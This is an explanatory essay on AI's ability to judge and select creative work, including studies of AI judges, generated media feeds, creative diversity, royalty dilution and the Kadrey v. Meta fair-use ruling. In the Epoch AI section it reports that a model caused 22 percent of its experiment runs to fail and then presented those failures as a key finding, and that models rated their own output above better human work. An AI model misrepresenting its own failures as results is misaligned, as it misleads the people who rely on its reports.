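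*Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026), from the media company Every, describes an attempt to do this in publishing. Every's Dan Shipper is training an AI copy editor on his colleague Kate Lee's past suggestions. The training material includes 30,027 edits.

Goldfarb accepts Prat's point in principle but sees several limits. One is that there may never be enough data about some kinds of judgement. A copy editor makes tens of thousands of small corrections, but a publisher might decide whether to start a new imprint only two or three times in her career.

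Tastes also change, and a model trained on last year's choices can miss the change. Frequent retraining would help, but only after some people have begun choosing differently.

Another difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A publisher who turns down a novel seldom learns how it would have sold under her imprint, so her records cover only the books she accepted, and software trained on them has the same gap. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that people have this problem too. Goldfarb agreed and said it creates a need for a model of how the world works. He suspected that language models had learned one from their training data, but he knew of no rigorous work on the question.

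Goldfarb is probably also right that machines will still have to learn from people what they want, however good they get at inferring what people leave unsaid. That guarantees a role for the audience, but it doesn't do much for editors or anyone else who hopes to earn a living from good taste. A listener tells a music service what she wants whenever she skips a song, and she isn't paid for it.

A person who can say in detail what is wanted still makes a difference. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to design tests hard enough to challenge other AI agents. When the agent chose the subject and method itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting test, so the test was far too easy. The researchers then asked for a test of whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on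 the version designed from a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 on the version designed from a detailed specification and source material that a person had chosen. On a second subject the detailed brief helped less, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4.

The unaided result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve. But so far, a short statement of intent has helped much less than a worked-out plan, and writing such a plan is closer to designing the test than to choosing between finished tests.

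Raj Nandan Sharma has a similar worry about the advice to rely on taste. In an essay quoted in *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership*, he argues that someone who only picks the best of a machine's outputs becomes "a discriminator in a mostly machine-driven loop". He is referring to generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that developers trained together with a second network, the discriminator, which told real pictures from generated ones. Once the generator was good enough, developers no longer needed the discriminator. Sharma thinks taste still matters, but he expects the role to be narrow and fragile for people who neither help build the work nor have a stake in the result.

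The way developers train reward models supports his view. A person who spends the day choosing between versions produces the kind of data a reward model learns from. An editor who rewrites the chapter or proposes a different book leaves a record harder to learn from, because her options were not limited to the drafts in front of her.

### Feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Meta put generated videos into feeds like TikTok's. OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September, with a model that produced video with matching dialogue and sound effects. Meta's equivalent was called Vibes. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether the format could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot".

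Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled through its feed for three hours on a Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). He then deleted the app.

Sora lasted about seven months. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin attributes the closure to Sora's use of computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes wider cuts to "side projects" that needed a lot of servers, while Google and xAI were pressing ahead. In October 2026 it reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up co-founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, which would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers.

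Sora's closure is weak evidence about whether machines can select. Users still thought up the videos and typed the requests, so the app never automated both choosing what to make and making it. The generative recommenders at Kuaishou and Yandex don't automate both either, since they only return items already in the catalogue.

But the closure does point to cost as an obstacle. A platform can generate one video and show it to a million people. If it makes a separate video for each person, it has to generate a million, or ten million if it picks each one from ten candidates. A personal feed with best-of-n selection is therefore one of the most expensive ways to show people video. Text is much cheaper to generate, so cost is less likely to stop a similar system for stories.

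### Machines and people reading the same stories

Even a very good scorer will not match every person's choice, because people disagree. In a study of professional work discussed by Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed on which of two pieces was better only about 70 percent of the time. AI judges can do well when the standard is fairly clear. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early test in which strong language models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time.

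Agreement is much lower for creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on pairs of texts for which people had recorded a preference. On average, the models picked the preferred text 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Reward models averaged 58.2 percent. Accuracy varied widely by genre. OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, picked the preferred text in about 72 percent of the poetry pairs but only 21.7 percent of the script pairs. Random guessing would have done far better on the scripts, so o3 must have been consistently rewarding something that readers disliked.

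Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories by people with 100 that five language models had written. Human readers and an AI judge rated them on eleven qualities without knowing where any story came from. These are some of the average marks out of five:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
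|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The readers saw no clear difference between the two groups on any of these four qualities, and they rated the AI stories higher on two others, authenticity and elaboration. The AI therefore succeeded at generating stories in this test.

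The AI judge failed at selection. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and value. Best-of-n selection would be impossible with this judge, because all the candidates would tie. A judge that compared stories in pairs might separate them better, but this one also did poorly on the human stories, where its marks did vary. Its creativity rankings correlated only weakly with the readers' rankings (0.23), and its surprise rankings essentially not at all (0.01).

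The judge's marks for creativity also seemed to measure something different from readers' marks. Readers' creativity marks correlated with their marks for novelty, originality and surprise, among other things. The judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and showed no correlation with surprise.

### A taste for machine prose

Other researchers have found that AI judges favour AI writing even when its content is no better. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by people, and larger models showed a stronger preference. If a magazine used a model to sort its submissions, the same preference could cause human writers to lose out to machine-written stories that readers would like no better.

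It is less clear whether each model favours its own work in particular. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters and with unrelated AI judges, and found that most judges gave extra credit to models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study of the bias and detected no such effect. As its title suggests, models may instead share a liking for machine-written prose. If so, a publisher couldn't remove the bias by having one company's model judge the output of another's.

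Familiarity may explain part of it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges tend to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because a model produces it by choosing likely words.

The preference can reverse when judges know, or think they know, who wrote a text. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau along with versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. People's choices were biased by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text was labelled as human, and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed people's prejudice against machine art during training and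 amplified it.

An AI judge may overrate unlabeled machine prose but underrate the same prose when it is labeled as machine-written. Developers can correct for a known bias, for example by training reward models on readers' choices. But a general-purpose chatbot asked to pick the best story is a poor substitute for an editor.

### Predicting what people like and recognising what is new

Predicting average taste is the easier task, and language models have some strengths in it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes an experiment by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans in which GPT-3, trained on text from before the Covid pandemic, predicted the attitudes and arguments that Republicans and Democrats would later express about vaccine mandates. The paper argues that models capture the most stereotypical human preferences, which may make them good at modelling large cultural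 trends, even though they miss much of the variation between people.

That strength is less useful for finding the next trend. The same paper cites evidence that ideas ahead of their time often come from people at the edges of a field, who have little influence in it. A model of typical preferences has less data to draw on at those edges, which is where a publisher looking for an unusual first novel would be searching.

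Average taste also depends on whose taste is averaged. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models from four developers to choose between pairs of films, and they tended to choose films that critics admire. To predict what would sell, a studio would have to train or instruct the model differently.

People have tried to predict hit songs for at least two decades. In 2008, Pachet and Roy titled a paper "Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science" after failing to predict popularity from the features of some 32,000 songs. *APEX* (2026), which cites that paper, applies hit prediction to AI-generated music and combines predictions of popularity with measures of aesthetic quality. Broad movements in taste may be easier to forecast than single hits. *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025) found regular patterns in what a whole country's library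 users borrowed. But a record label has to choose particular songs, and a forecast of public taste only narrows the choice.

Most direct tests of whether AI can recognise novelty come from science, where experts can compare an idea with earlier work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested how well software, including language models and three leading reward models, could reproduce scientists' ratings of research ideas. None of the software judged novelty well, and the language models gave nearly every idea a similar, fairly favourable mark. They came closest to the experts when estimating whether a hypothesis was true.

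The same tendency appears on a benchmark introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which asks models to rate the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and the other models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified an idea in the lowest category. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the test with other models and got much the same result, although Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the extremes. A model that hardly ever gives a 5 is little help in finding a remarkable idea among many competent ones.

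When AI judges do rate something as novel, they may be wrong. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from published papers with questions written by models. AI judges heavily favoured the models' questions as more novel, while specialists in the field preferred those from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious. The verdicts can also depend on the wording of the instructions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that plausible changes to the instructions could shift a judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and that the same change could improve one model's accuracy and push another's below chance.

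Findings about scientific ideas may not carry over to songs, where novelty is only part of what makes the work good, but the result for stories points the same way. Tutone and colleagues found that their AI judge tended to rate stories as less original and novel when their wording was harder for the same model to predict. Human readers also slightly preferred predictable text, so a scorer that favours it may please most of them. But it would be likely to pass over a writer whose wording is very hard to predict.

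### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In most of these studies, a model rates something in isolation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested judgement as part of ordinary work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

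*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one.

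In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

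The models' weaknesses in research were largely failures of selection. They reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts even though more drafts would have cost very little, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. In the bicycle model's terms, keeping a first attempt shows a lack of opportunity judgement, and failing to recognise that someone else's version is better shows a lack of payoff judgement.

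*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar problem. AI agents proposed research directions that impressed expert reviewers, then quickly abandoned them because of tests on poor or artificial data. The agents could often tell that something was wrong, but were much worse at deciding what to do about it. Their reviews of their own work raised many of the faults that the experts later found, but they added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

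Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking the model for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, with almost no further guidance. It made a video with a twist ending in a single attempt, and Mollick thought the video showed creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert. He also thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The video shows what a model can do with an open brief, but it is only one example, and Epoch's tests give a better idea of how often a model does this well.

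The boundary is also moving quickly. Fable's average was 17 points higher in November than its predecessor's in October. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

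## The view that cheaper tools bring more makers and more good work

Cheap tools let many more people make the works that people or machines then choose from. Someone with a tune in her head but no instrument can now get a recording of it. A father who can't draw can illustrate a story for his children. On this view, culture grows, and some of the newcomers have good ideas that would otherwise have gone unused.

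Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Art and the science of generative AI*. They called generative AI "a new medium with its own distinct affordances", meaning that it makes some things easy that older tools made hard. Their main precedent is photography. Some nineteenth-century artists feared it, and it took over most of the portrait trade, but it also freed painting from realism and helped bring about Impressionism. Critics called digital sampling the end of music, but it helped produce hip hop. However, they thought the number of working artists might rise while their average wages fell. Two of the 14 authors worked for Adobe, which sells generative tools, and three had tested models for OpenAI as consultants.

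If generative AI is a new medium, it should develop forms of its own. Mikey Shulman runs Suno, whose software makes songs from written descriptions. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he describes users combining trap with a sitar, or country music with the drum-machine sounds of hip hop. Some make microtonal music, which uses pitches between the notes of a piano. Suno trained its models on raw sound partly to allow this, because a model built around the twelve notes of the Western scale could not produce any others. Blends of existing genres are modest evidence of a new art form, although hip hop also began with people recombining other people's records.

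### Songs for an audience of one

MIDiA Research's *The future of the music creator economy* estimates that the number of musicians worldwide grew by 33 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the number of "music creators", which includes users of generative AI, grew by 167 percent to 148.7 million. It is debatable whether typing a request makes someone a music creator, and many of these people don't want an audience.

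In *Suno, Alexa, and the rise of 'create to consume'*, Woods, Mulligan and colleagues describe two occasions when people might generate music for themselves. Someone has an idea for a song that suits her mood, or a streaming service recommends something she doesn't like and she asks for a new song instead. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant can already pass such requests to Suno. Woods and colleagues expect generated music to compete mainly with background music, such as the quiet beats people play while studying. They warn record companies not to assume that generated music is too poor to matter, because television companies once thought the same about home-made video, and Americans now watch more YouTube than Netflix on their smart TVs. They also worry that people who generate whatever suits them will hear unfamiliar music even less often.

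Shulman says that 90 percent of Suno's users on any given day make something, mostly with no plan to take it elsewhere. He compares it to cooking, which people enjoy even when a restaurant would give them a better meal. The day before the interview, he had made two songs with his five-year-old, and he admits that almost nobody else would want to hear them. Shulman has an obvious interest in the argument, but the example is a good one. MIDiA Research's *Why the music industry needs to learn to live with AI* describes a growing number of people who treat making music as entertainment and have no dreams of stardom, a trend that began before AI.

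A song like that has served its purpose once the child laughs at it. But it adds nothing to what other people can listen to, so the claim that audiences will also get better work needs a separate argument.

### The random long tail

In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2016), the economists Aguiar and Waldfogel studied how much listeners had gained from the growth in recorded music before generative AI. Digital technology had made music much cheaper to record and release, and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008.

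The usual explanation for such gains is the "long tail". A record shop has room only for popular albums, while an online shop can stock everything, including thousands of albums that each sell a few copies. Listeners benefit only a little, because most of the extra albums appeal to few people and have close substitutes.

Aguiar and Waldfogel pointed out that this account assumes everyone already knows which albums are popular. A label deciding whether to make a record has only an estimate:

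Estimated revenue = true revenue + error

A label releases a record if it expects the record to earn more than it costs. Suppose the cost falls from $100,000 to $30,000 (the figures are invented). If labels always predicted earnings correctly, every additional record would earn between $30,000 and $100,000, and none would be a hit. But labels make large errors, so a record they expected to earn $40,000 might earn $2 million, and no label would have released it at the old cost. The gain from releasing more works when nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed is called the random long tail.

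Aguiar and Waldfogel modeled the music market, using sales of digital tracks in 17 countries in 2011, to estimate how much listeners gain when more music is released. They compared two ways of tripling the number of new products, one in which labels predicted success imperfectly and one in which they predicted it perfectly. The gain in consumer surplus, the value listeners get beyond what they pay, was nearly twenty times as large with imperfect prediction. They present the calculation as an illustration, and it depends heavily on how badly labels predict. Some evidence suggests that they predict badly. Major labels can usually sign the most promising artists, yet a growing share of best-selling records came from artists on independent labels whom the majors had passed over.

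### When more works mean better works

The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-n selection, except that the works now come from many makers. Suppose their quality follows the same bell curve, with an average of 0. As the number of works grows from 100 to 1,000, the quality of the best one rises from about 2.5 to about 3.2 because there are more chances of an exceptional work, even though nobody has become more talented.

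Now suppose that machine-made works vary just as much but are two points worse on average.

| Number of works | Best work when the average is 0 | Best work when the average is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

If people release 100 works and machines add 1,000, the best machine-made work scores only about 1.2. About eleven of the human works score higher, so the machine-made works add almost nothing but quantity. If machines added a million works instead, the best of them would usually beat the best human work.

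Starting from 100 works, making ten times as many compensates for an average about 0.7 points lower, and making a thousand times as many compensates for about 1.9 points. So making more works improves the best ones if the new works are only a little worse than the old ones, or if there are an enormous number of them. It also helps if their quality varies a lot. If machine-made works had the same average as human ones but varied half as much, the best of 1,000 would score only 1.6, hardly better than the best of ten human works.

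Audiences benefit from this only if somebody finds the best work. A listener who picks at random from the 100 human works gets an average quality of 0. After the 1,000 machine-made works arrive, that average falls to −1.8, even if one of the million works still to come is a masterpiece.

Aguiar and Waldfogel thought the music industry had coped well with the problem of finding good songs among so many releases. When a radio station tried out an unfamiliar song, thousands of people had to listen to it. Pandora and Spotify could try the song on a few listeners who already liked something similar, and online critics also helped sort new releases. This was reassuring when the number of releases had tripled, but Aguiar and Waldfogel left the time and effort of finding good music out of their calculation, and that omission matters much more when the number of works grows a hundredfold.

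### Whether AI makes works more alike

The table also assumes that each work is independent of the others. If a thousand people ask the same model for a story and get variations on ten plots, the best plot will be about as good as the best of ten. In 2023, Epstein and colleagues thought variety might increase because more people would make art, or decrease because models tend to reproduce what is common in their training data. They left the question open.

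Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this view, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

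| | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with writers working alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with writers working alone | +3.7% | +9.0% |

"Usefulness" here meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could grow into a publishable book. Nearly all the benefit went to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified by asking participants for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas available, these writers caught up with the most creative ones, whose stories hardly changed. This supports the claim that AI lets more people carry out an idea well, although here the AI often supplied the idea too.

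Doshi and Hauser also used software to measure how similar the stories were in meaning. Stories by writers with access to AI were closer to the average story in their group than human-only stories were. Similarity rose by 10.7 percent of the range of human-only scores when writers could get one AI idea, and by 8.9 percent when they could get five. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using the tool but the stories as a whole become less varied.

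The creative gain from working with AI is modest, but it has held up across studies. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one toy-design task in which only 6 percent of ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of the ideas people had on their own.

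### How much variety costs, and how to get it back

Less variety is a problem for audiences only if it means they lose good works. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, using ideas for products that would sell to college students for less than $50. They asked college-age people how likely they would be to buy each of 400 products, 200 proposed by MBA students in 2021 and 200 by GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, but they made up 35 of the 40 highest rated. They also had a higher average rating than the students' ideas, and their ratings varied about as much.

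The students' ideas were more unusual, but many weren't very good. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 came up with the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and appeal. For a company looking for a product to sell next year, the lost variety seems to have mattered very little. Art may be different, because people are poor at predicting in a survey that they would like something they have never come across.

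Terwiesch and colleagues also recovered most of the variety. On their scale, where higher means more diverse, the students scored 0.77 and the original GPT-4 scored 0.59. Most later models scored higher than GPT-4, though OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76. Increasing the number of generated ideas from 100 to 1,000 also steadily widened the range they covered, although they still missed some of the students' ideas.

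People restore some variety when they edit AI drafts. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a pitch for a camera, half of them with an optional AI assistant. The assistant's first drafts were strikingly similar, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. The final texts were much more varied, though still more alike than those written without AI. They also paid half of the participants for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among those using AI, the reward for originality clearly increased variety in the camera pitches, but the effect on the stories was too small to be sure of. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice may not make their writing more varied.

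In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception. They asked people for very short stories and for creative hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, and another blamed aliens. The model repeatedly suggested dark matter. When people copied or lightly edited the model's answers, variety fell. But when the model only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, though the stories were slightly less varied.

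Their formula shows why moderate use of AI can also increase variety. Pick two works at random and ask how different they are. If a share x of people use AI, the average difference is:

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

Suppose the average difference is 0.6 between two human works, 0.4 between two AI-assisted works and 0.7 between one of each, because AI-assisted works resemble one another but not human ones (these figures are invented). Variety, measured as the average difference across all pairs of works, is 0.6 when nobody uses AI. It rises to 0.625 when a quarter of people use it, returns to 0.6 at half and falls to 0.4 when everybody does. Nguyen and colleagues saw variety rise and then fall in this way in several cases when the assistant drew on five different models and a range of invented personas. They simulated the level of adoption by mixing works from separate groups, so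 nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to follow others in using AI.

Researchers disagree about which part of the work people should keep. Nguyen and colleagues got more variety when people wrote the final version. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of short metaphors, instead recommends that people think up the ideas, preferably in their native language, and let AI refine them.

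### Rubbish first, art later

One can accept that most generated work is poor and much of it alike, and still argue that new media usually start this way. In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard traces the pattern back to the printing press, which filled Britain with penny chapbooks and ballads. In the early 1700s, poor writers around London's Grub Street turned out pamphlets and sensational stories so quickly that the street's name became an insult. Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. By 1908 there were about 8,000 nickelodeons, cheap cinemas that showed films non-stop and needed a constant supply of them. Studios making B-movies in the 1960s and 1970s trained Martin Scorsese and Francis Ford Coppola.

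These names are biased evidence because they are the ones people still know. Historians remember Grub Street partly because Defoe and Swift wrote for it, and hardly anyone reads the rest. The same bias affects the choice of media. Ringtones were a big business in the 2000s but left very little that anyone wants to hear, so they seldom appear in histories of this kind. We can tell from the work that survived that good work can appear among a lot of poor work, but not how often that happens or whether Swift would have written just as well in a less crowded market.

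A fairer test would count everything people released, including the failures. Aguiar and Waldfogel come closer because they used sales from a whole market. But some records will be best-sellers every year, whatever their quality. If more of them come from independent labels, that shows the major labels missed some records that sold well, but doesn't by itself show that the best-sellers got better.

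Béchard's examples also depend on practice. Scorsese learned to direct by directing cheap films, and Samuel Johnson made his early living among the hacks of Grub Street. A person who asks Suno for a song practises describing and choosing, but gets no better at playing or arranging. That could be adequate training for a new form that consists mostly of describing and choosing, but it is poor training for the older ones. MIDiA Research expects a smaller proportion of people who start making music with AI to go on to buy music-making tools, but more new buyers overall, because so many more people will have started.

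## The view that sheer volume lowers what human creators earn

The random long tail benefits audiences, but creators can still lose income through dilution, as more works share much the same time and money. Even poor works can cause this if they draw some of that time or money. For example, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a sample of self-published fiction on Amazon, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

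Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, uses a formula for how attention responds to a growing catalogue:

Likes = people^α × works^(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose α is 0.5. Ten thousand people and 100 works then produce 1,000 likes, or 10 per work. With 400 works, the same people produce 2,000 likes, but only 5 per work. The larger catalogue pleases people more often, but a creator paid per like earns half as much from each work.

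### How a royalty pool spreads the loss

Dilution is easiest to see in a royalty pool, a fixed sum of subscription money that a service shares among works in proportion to their use:

Human creators' income = pool × human plays ÷ all plays

If a streaming service divides $1,000,000 among 100 million plays of human work, each play earns one cent. If 25 million plays of AI work are added, the same money covers 125 million plays, so each earns 0.8 cents and human creators get $800,000. A musician with a million plays gets $8,000 instead of $10,000, even though nobody has stopped listening to her. If the AI plays had replaced human ones, human creators would have got $750,000, only a little less. In a shop, by contrast, an AI-made album costs a musician money only if somebody buys it instead of hers.

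The number of AI works uploaded doesn't appear in the formula. If AI works made up half of all uploads but received 1 percent of plays, they would earn 1 percent of the pool, or $10,000. A service could accept millions of tracks that nobody plays without lowering anyone's royalties, although a new musician might be harder to find among them.

The pool may also grow. In the example, human creators earn their full $1,000,000 again if AI music attracts enough new subscribers to raise the pool by 25 percent. That is plausible if people join to make or hear AI songs. But an existing subscriber who leaves AI music on while she sleeps adds hundreds of plays without adding money to the pool.

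AI works may also compete mainly with each other. Suppose listeners want 25 million plays of quiet background music from AI and don't care which tracks they get. If the number of AI tracks rises tenfold, each gets a tenth as many plays, and human creators still receive $800,000. Dilution then has a limit, which depends on how much time people are willing to give to AI music. That is more reassuring for a singer with devoted fans than for a composer of background music, whose listeners may not care which tracks they get either.

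### Why a platform might keep buying from people

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) explains why a platform might keep paying people even if AI work costs almost nothing. In the paper's model, a platform needs a certain amount of content in each of several fields, such as sport and pop music. Each field has one creator, and only that creator knows what the work costs to make. The platform also has an AI tool that is almost free to run but needs human work to learn from.

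The platform begins by announcing how much it will buy, and at what price, for any costs the creators might report. The creators then report their costs, and the platform buys their work, pays them and uses AI to supply the rest. In a single field, the amounts have to satisfy:

Human works + μ × (human works)^γ ≥ works needed

Here μ measures how much AI content the human work makes possible. The exponent γ is between 0 and 1, so each extra human work usually adds less AI content than the one before. Suppose the platform needs 120 videos and γ is 0.5. If μ is 2, the platform can buy 100 human videos and generate the other 20. If better AI raises μ to 14, the platform can buy 36 and generate 84.

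The amount of human work a platform buys can't fall to zero, because its AI would then have nothing to learn from. If the platform covers several fields, the AI can also learn from work in other fields, but Ai and colleagues prove that the platform still buys some human work in every field. The first few works in a field are cheap to make and help the AI most. The platform may even buy more work than its audience wants in a cheap field, because the surplus helps the AI produce content in an expensive one.

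This is limited comfort for creators, since the platform in the example went from buying 100 human videos to 36. The model represents each field with a single creator, so a field can survive in the model even if most of the people who work in it have to leave. The model also fixes the total amount of content needed, so it leaves out any growth in demand.

### Market dilution in copyright law

Creators who lose income this way might ask AI companies to pay for the works their models were trained on. In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is generally illegal unless it is fair use. Courts decide this by weighing four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. Companies copy whole books to train their models, but the models seldom reproduce them. The dispute is over whether competition from the different books a model writes counts as harm to the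 market for the originals.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered this question in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words from any of the books. They also argued that they had lost the chance to sell Meta a licence, which Chhabria rejected as circular, because anyone who copies a work could have paid for permission, and so the copyright owner would always win on this point.

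He was much more sympathetic to an argument the authors had barely made, that authors will have less incentive to write if a company can use copyrighted books to build a product that floods the market with similar books. He reasoned that a model's romance novel can take a sale from a person's even if the two share no sentences. Earlier cases usually compared an original with one other work, whose indirect effect on sales would be small, but a language model can produce millions of competing works.

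Chhabria expected some authors to suffer more than others. He doubted that AI books would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He expected news articles and gardening guides to be more vulnerable to competition from AI than novels, because readers of novels care more about an author's creative choices.

Meta replied that competition from works that don't infringe copyright is legitimate. Chhabria disagreed because training on copyrighted books makes the models write better. The legal harm should therefore be measured against a world where language models exist but haven't learned from those books, so it could be much smaller than the economic harm. Suppose AI novels cost an author $10,000 a year, and would have cost her $9,000 if the model had been trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books (the figures are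 invented). Only $1,000 of her loss is due to the copying.

The authors lost the case. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and had no evidence that AI books were hurting their sales. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria nevertheless predicted that authors who could prove dilution would often win such cases.

Judge Alsup had dismissed the same concern two days earlier in the Anthropic case. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing works. Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time.

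The US Copyright Office had supported the idea of dilution in a report on AI training about six weeks before either ruling. The report appeared in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version, with no substantive changes expected in the final one, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*. In a passage reproduced in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy*, the Office acknowledged that the idea was "uncharted territory" but pointed out that the law refers to any effect on the market. It expected authors to face more competition for sales and readers to have more trouble finding their books. The Office disagreed with Chhabria about licences. It thought fair use should be harder to establish where companies can buy licences for training data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

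Critics reply that competition is not infringement. A novelist who reads a hundred thrillers and writes her own may take sales from all of them, but she has broken no law unless she copied their expression. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that dilution departs from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, where the Supreme Court said in 1994 that the only relevant harm is market substitution. Chhabria relied on the same case, so the disagreement is over whether indirect substitution counts. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) repeated the objection in December 2026, opening a series on AI and copyright under the heading "Competition Is Not Infringement".

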